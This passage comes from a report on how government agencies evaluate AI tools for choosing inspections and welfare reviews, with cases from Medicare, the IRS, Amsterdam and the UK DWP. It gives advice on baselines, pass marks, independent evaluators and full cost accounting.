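Certification doesn't establish what would have happened without the system. In its first year the system produced leads for 536 new investigations and added information to 511 that were already under way. Some of the 511 would surely have succeeded without it, and some of the new investigations might have begun a few months later with a complaint. Investigators also had less time for other leads while they worked on the system's. The inspector general asked the department to give its contractors written instructions on when to credit a saving to the system. That would make the records more consistent, but contractors would still be guessing what would have happened otherwise.

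The certified returns do show how much of the savings could have happened anyway before the system stopped paying for itself:

highest tolerable share = 1 − (1 ÷ certified return)

In 2014, the system would have lost money only if investigators could have found more than 65% of the certified savings by other means, which is a comfortable margin. In the second year, the threshold was only 25%.

Medicare could measure the share of the system's apparent findings that investigators would have made without it by withholding a random sample of less urgent leads for six months. If investigators caught 60 of every 100 suppliers whose leads they received and 30 of every 100 whose leads were withheld, they would have found half of the money credited to the system anyway. Medicare would lose some money on the withheld leads, and the result would apply only to less urgent cases. But testing a few hundred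 leads could settle the question, which three years of certification did not do.

### What the British and American rules require

In Britain, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's main guide to evaluation, states that all policies, programmes and projects should have a proportionate evaluation. It counts a change in delivery method as an intervention, which would include a new way of choosing inspections. A full evaluation covers how staff use the tool, what changed because of it, and whether the benefits justify the cost. But evaluation is mandatory only in a few cases, such as regulations with a built-in duty to review, so a department that ignores this advice for an AI tool will usually not be breaking a rule.

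The government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, gives more specific advice. Evaluators should consider a randomised trial first, because an agency can easily control who has access to software. They should also record exactly what staff do before the tool arrives, and keep evaluating at regular intervals after the full launch.

The guidance also suggests randomising encouragement to use a tool when everyone already has it. Suppose an inspectorate has given all its inspectors an assistant, but only 30% use it. The inspectorate trains a randomly chosen half of them to use it, and use in that half rises to 60%. If the trained half finds 23 violations per 100 inspections and the rest find 22, the 30-percentage-point increase in use led to one more violation found per 100 inspections. The assistant therefore helped the inspectors who started using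 it because of the training find about 3.3 more violations per 100 inspections (1 ÷ 0.3). This estimate is valid only if the training doesn't make people better inspectors in some other way, and it needs a large sample because most inspectors don't change their habits.

Government evaluation planning is improving from a low base. The Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, reports that the share of major government projects with good evaluation plans rose from 8% in 2019 to over 34% in 2025. About two-thirds still lack a good plan, and many inspection tools are too small to count as major projects. The unit plans to attach evaluation conditions to departments' spending settlements. These may have more influence than guidance because departments must agree to them to get their money.

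The American rules are more binding but require less. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit, data quality, costs and the findings of a reviewer who did not build the system. Afterwards, the agency has to monitor the system's performance. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that don't meet the requirements, although they can grant waivers and exempt some pilots. The memorandum was still the standard in September 2026, when a watchdog used it to judge the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS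 has written the memorandum's requirements, and the Treasury's plan for meeting them, into its own AI policy.

An agency can meet all these requirements without comparing the tool with what its officials would have done. A targeting tool that performs as its designers expected, and whose accuracy never falls, could pass even if experienced inspectors choose better sites. Under the British guidance, agencies should make this comparison, but they face no deadline or penalty.

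### Practice at the US tax agency

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined the records for five of the agency's AI uses. One had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents. IRS managers said that their staff had done the checks but that writing them down had not been a priority.

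Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, and the managers may be right that the checks took place. But an outsider can't repeat a check that nobody recorded, and neither can the IRS once the employee who did it leaves. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using as of November 2026, about seven months after the memorandum's deadline.

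GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds and had not assessed the risks of some. In a post about its findings, GAO explained that the IRS had not stated an expected benefit for more than a quarter of the uses GAO reviewed. Without a stated benefit, an evaluator has no claim to test. GAO also learned of several tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the IRS's inventory.

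Even when the IRS collects performance data, the data may be unusable. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA found the data on the agency's taxpayer chatbots too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked. TIGTA recommended that the IRS check the data and set standards for effectiveness, both of which would have been easier before launch.

For audits, by contrast, the IRS already has outcomes it could learn from. Another TIGTA report, described by the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, found that the agency's models for selecting returns led to many audits that changed nothing, and that the IRS could use the results of completed audits to improve the models. A high no-change rate is a good reason to compare a model with the alternative, though it doesn't prove that the model is worse.

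### Two welfare agencies test models on real claims

#### Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city tried to make it fair by leaving out nationality and gender, consulting outside experts, and testing the model for bias on past cases. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data until the difference largely disappeared.

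In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications for about three months and compared it with its caseworkers. The city measured how many applications each flagged, how often the flags were right, and whether some groups were wrongly flagged more often. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The responsible alderman, an elected member of the city's executive, ended the project that November.

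The backtest results were misleading about fairness as well as accuracy, and only the pilot revealed this. The city had spent roughly half a million euros by then, but it stopped rather than ask for another round of adjustments. It later let journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examine the system, so other cities can learn from the failure without spending the same money.

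#### The UK Department for Work and Pensions

DWP told MPs in November 2026 that it was running a limited live test of a model for selecting Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is Britain's main working-age benefit, and a review checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions on the claims, and that researchers worry the model could disadvantage some claimants. DWP does not appear to have published what it is measuring or what result would make it stop, and the department itself seems to decide whether to continue.

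DWP should be able to compare the model with its current way of choosing reviews. Its staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, or about £505 per review. DWP could use the model to choose half of the next 20,000 reviews and the current method to choose the other half, then compare the savings per review, the share of claimants reviewed unnecessarily, and the results for different groups. The earlier figures alone would be a poor baseline, because the remaining claims may differ from those already checked.

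DWP has already used another model for several years to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, the repayable sums that people can get while waiting for their first payment. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), a DWP spokesperson calls this model "three times better at identifying fraud risk", without saying what it is better than. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, shows that the comparison is between the requests the model flags and a random sample.

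Comparing a tool with random selection alone doesn't show whether it improves on officials' own judgement. In the invented agency, officials already find violators 2.75 times as often as random selection would, so a tool that finds them three times as often would be only slightly better. The comparison also assumes that DWP staff's decisions are correct. If staff know which requests the model flagged, they may reject more of them for that reason alone.

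The savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, put them at less than £5 million over three years, or at most about £700 for each of the roughly 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud, citing a fall in estimated advances fraud from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. But these ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen, and even a real fall would not show how much the model contributed.

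Trendall reports that DWP did not say, when asked, whether the model had saved more than it cost. In its own fairness analysis, the department found that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although those flags were less often correct, and concluded that the model was not working as well as expected. The department has promised to retrain the model and publish an assessment of its effectiveness.

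Parliament has had trouble getting clear answers. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This may be accurate, since a review or staff check is not a fraud investigation, but it gave the MP no rates. DWP has also corrected its evidence about the review programme as a whole. An official told MPs that the reviews had initially delivered a return of seven to one, and DWP later changed this to "was initially expected to deliver".

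### What makes a claim checkable

An agency can make its claims much easier to check by making a few decisions before it switches the tool on. It should start by recording a baseline, because it can't reliably reconstruct one later. DWP had this problem in its Copilot trial, when it had to ask people to remember how interested in AI they had been. An inspectorate needs at least a year of records on how staff chose cases, how long each case took and what they found. Those records should use the same definition of a serious violation that the inspectorate will use after it introduces the tool.

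#### One main outcome and a pass mark

The agency should also name one primary outcome before seeing the results. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes for a tool that has no effect, and tests each at the usual 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It can still report the other nine outcomes.

A pass mark turns the outcome into a decision. Suppose the invented agency's targeting tool costs as much each year as 40 inspections. At the officials' hit rate of 22%, those inspections would find about nine violators, so the tool has to find at least nine more per 1,000 inspections to be worth buying, or 0.9 percentage points. The agency splits its 1,000 inspections equally between the tool and its officials, and commits to three rules:

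- If the whole confidence interval for the improvement is above 0.9 points, it keeps the tool.
- If the whole interval is below 0.9 points, it drops the tool.
- If the interval includes 0.9 points, it extends the trial for a year and then decides.

With 500 inspections on each side, the interval extends a little over 5 points either way, so the tool needs a measured lead of about 6 points to pass in the first year. The agency may think this too strict for a cheap tool and accept weaker evidence. That is reasonable if it decides beforehand, but lowering the standard after a disappointing result would be suspicious. The agency should also set limits on harm, such as a maximum rate of wrong flags in any group. Exceeding a limit can end the trial, however many violators the tool finds.

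#### An evaluator who does not own the tool

Even when people who built or bought a tool test it honestly, they make dozens of small choices, such as which cases to exclude, and it is hard not to make them in the tool's favour. According to The Stack, a DWP director promised MPs that teams "not running the system" would oversee its analyses. This is better than letting the owners judge their own work, but both teams answer to the same managers. Medicare's inspector general had more independence and used it to refuse certification in the first year. A small inspectorate could get much of the same benefit by asking a university or another agency to hold the data and run an analysis that everyone agreed in advance.

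The agency should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. If 20 agencies test the same useless tool, about one will find a significant difference by chance. If only agencies with good news publish, the other 19 results go unpublished and more agencies buy the tool. DWP argues that detail about its model could help fraudsters, and withheld 17 fields of the transparency record. That argument is reasonable for the features that raise a claimant's score, but it is much harder to see how a fraudster could use the hit rate, the number of wrong flags or the cost.

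#### Full costs

Agencies often count the licence fee and leave out the work the tool creates. In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays £150,000 a year for a model that flags 2,000 claims, of which 400 turn out to be overpaid by an average of £2,500.

| Item | How the agency calculates it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments identified | 400 × £2,500 | £1,000,000 |
| Expected to be recovered | 60% of the above | £600,000 |
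| Not found without the model | 70% of the above | £420,000 |
| Licence | | £150,000 |
| Maintenance and data | 30% of the licence | £45,000 |
| Staff time checking flags | 2,000 × 2 hours × £40 | £160,000 |
| Cost to people flagged wrongly | 1,600 × £30 | £48,000 |

The overpayments identified come to £6.70 for every pound of the licence fee. But the model actually added £420,000 at a full cost of £403,000, a return of £1.04 per pound. If the agency recovered only half of the overpayments instead of 60%, the model would lose money. The £30 cost for each wrongly flagged person is the least certain figure, and is probably far too low for anyone whose payments stop while staff investigate.

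Agencies often can't fill in such a table. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the IRS unit running much of the agency's AI work expected to spend $32 million on AI in the 2026 financial year, excluding maintenance and some staff costs, and that those staff costs alone could add more than 30%. The British government says its financial systems can't produce annual figures for departments' spending on digital projects, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Yet it has promoted an estimate that digital technology could save £45 billion a year. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called this saving "supposed" and warned that such hype teaches civil servants that optimism earns more reward than honesty.

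### When the tool changes every few months

Agencies and vendors sometimes object that a proper evaluation takes a year or more, by which time the vendor has replaced the model. The trials of AI assistants described earlier support this objection, since much stronger models were available by the time some of the results came out. An agency that waits for a final answer before using any AI tool could miss real benefits.

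An agency can check a new version in days if it keeps a fixed set of test cases. Suppose it has 400 files for which experts have established the right answers. The old version gets 360 right and the new one gets 368. Comparing them file by file shows that the new version corrected 20 of the old mistakes and made 12 new ones. A split of 20 to 12 could easily be due to chance, so the agency can't yet say that the new version is better. If nine of the 12 new mistakes involve missing safety certificates, the agency may want to keep the old version for those files until the vendor fixes the problem.

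The agency should keep the files from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to them. It should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It should also add recent cases every year and report them separately, since old files can't test how the model handles a new rule. To do all this, the agency needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version available during the test. Without these terms, the agency may learn of a new model only when the tool's results change.

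A fixed set of test files can't show how staff respond to a new version, or whether firms comply more. To measure these effects, the agency can permanently leave a small random share of its cases to officials working without the tool. Each new version then has a comparison group from its first day. If the vendor releases four versions a year, the agency will have too few cases to judge each one, but it can pool cases across versions to learn whether using the vendor's latest model beats not using it. This is usually the choice the agency faces, because it can rarely go back to an old version for long. The random share also protects against the worst case, in which every version passes its test on the files while officials gradually stop checking the tool's answers.

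The objection is strongest for cheap tools with little influence on decisions. An assistant that corrects the grammar of letters doesn't need a year-long trial, and HM Treasury's principle of proportionality allows for a lighter evaluation. The objection is weakest for tools that choose whom to investigate, because an inspection regime built around them can last for a decade even if the tools themselves change every few months. The agency will also find it harder to return to the old method once the officials who knew how to choose cases have left.
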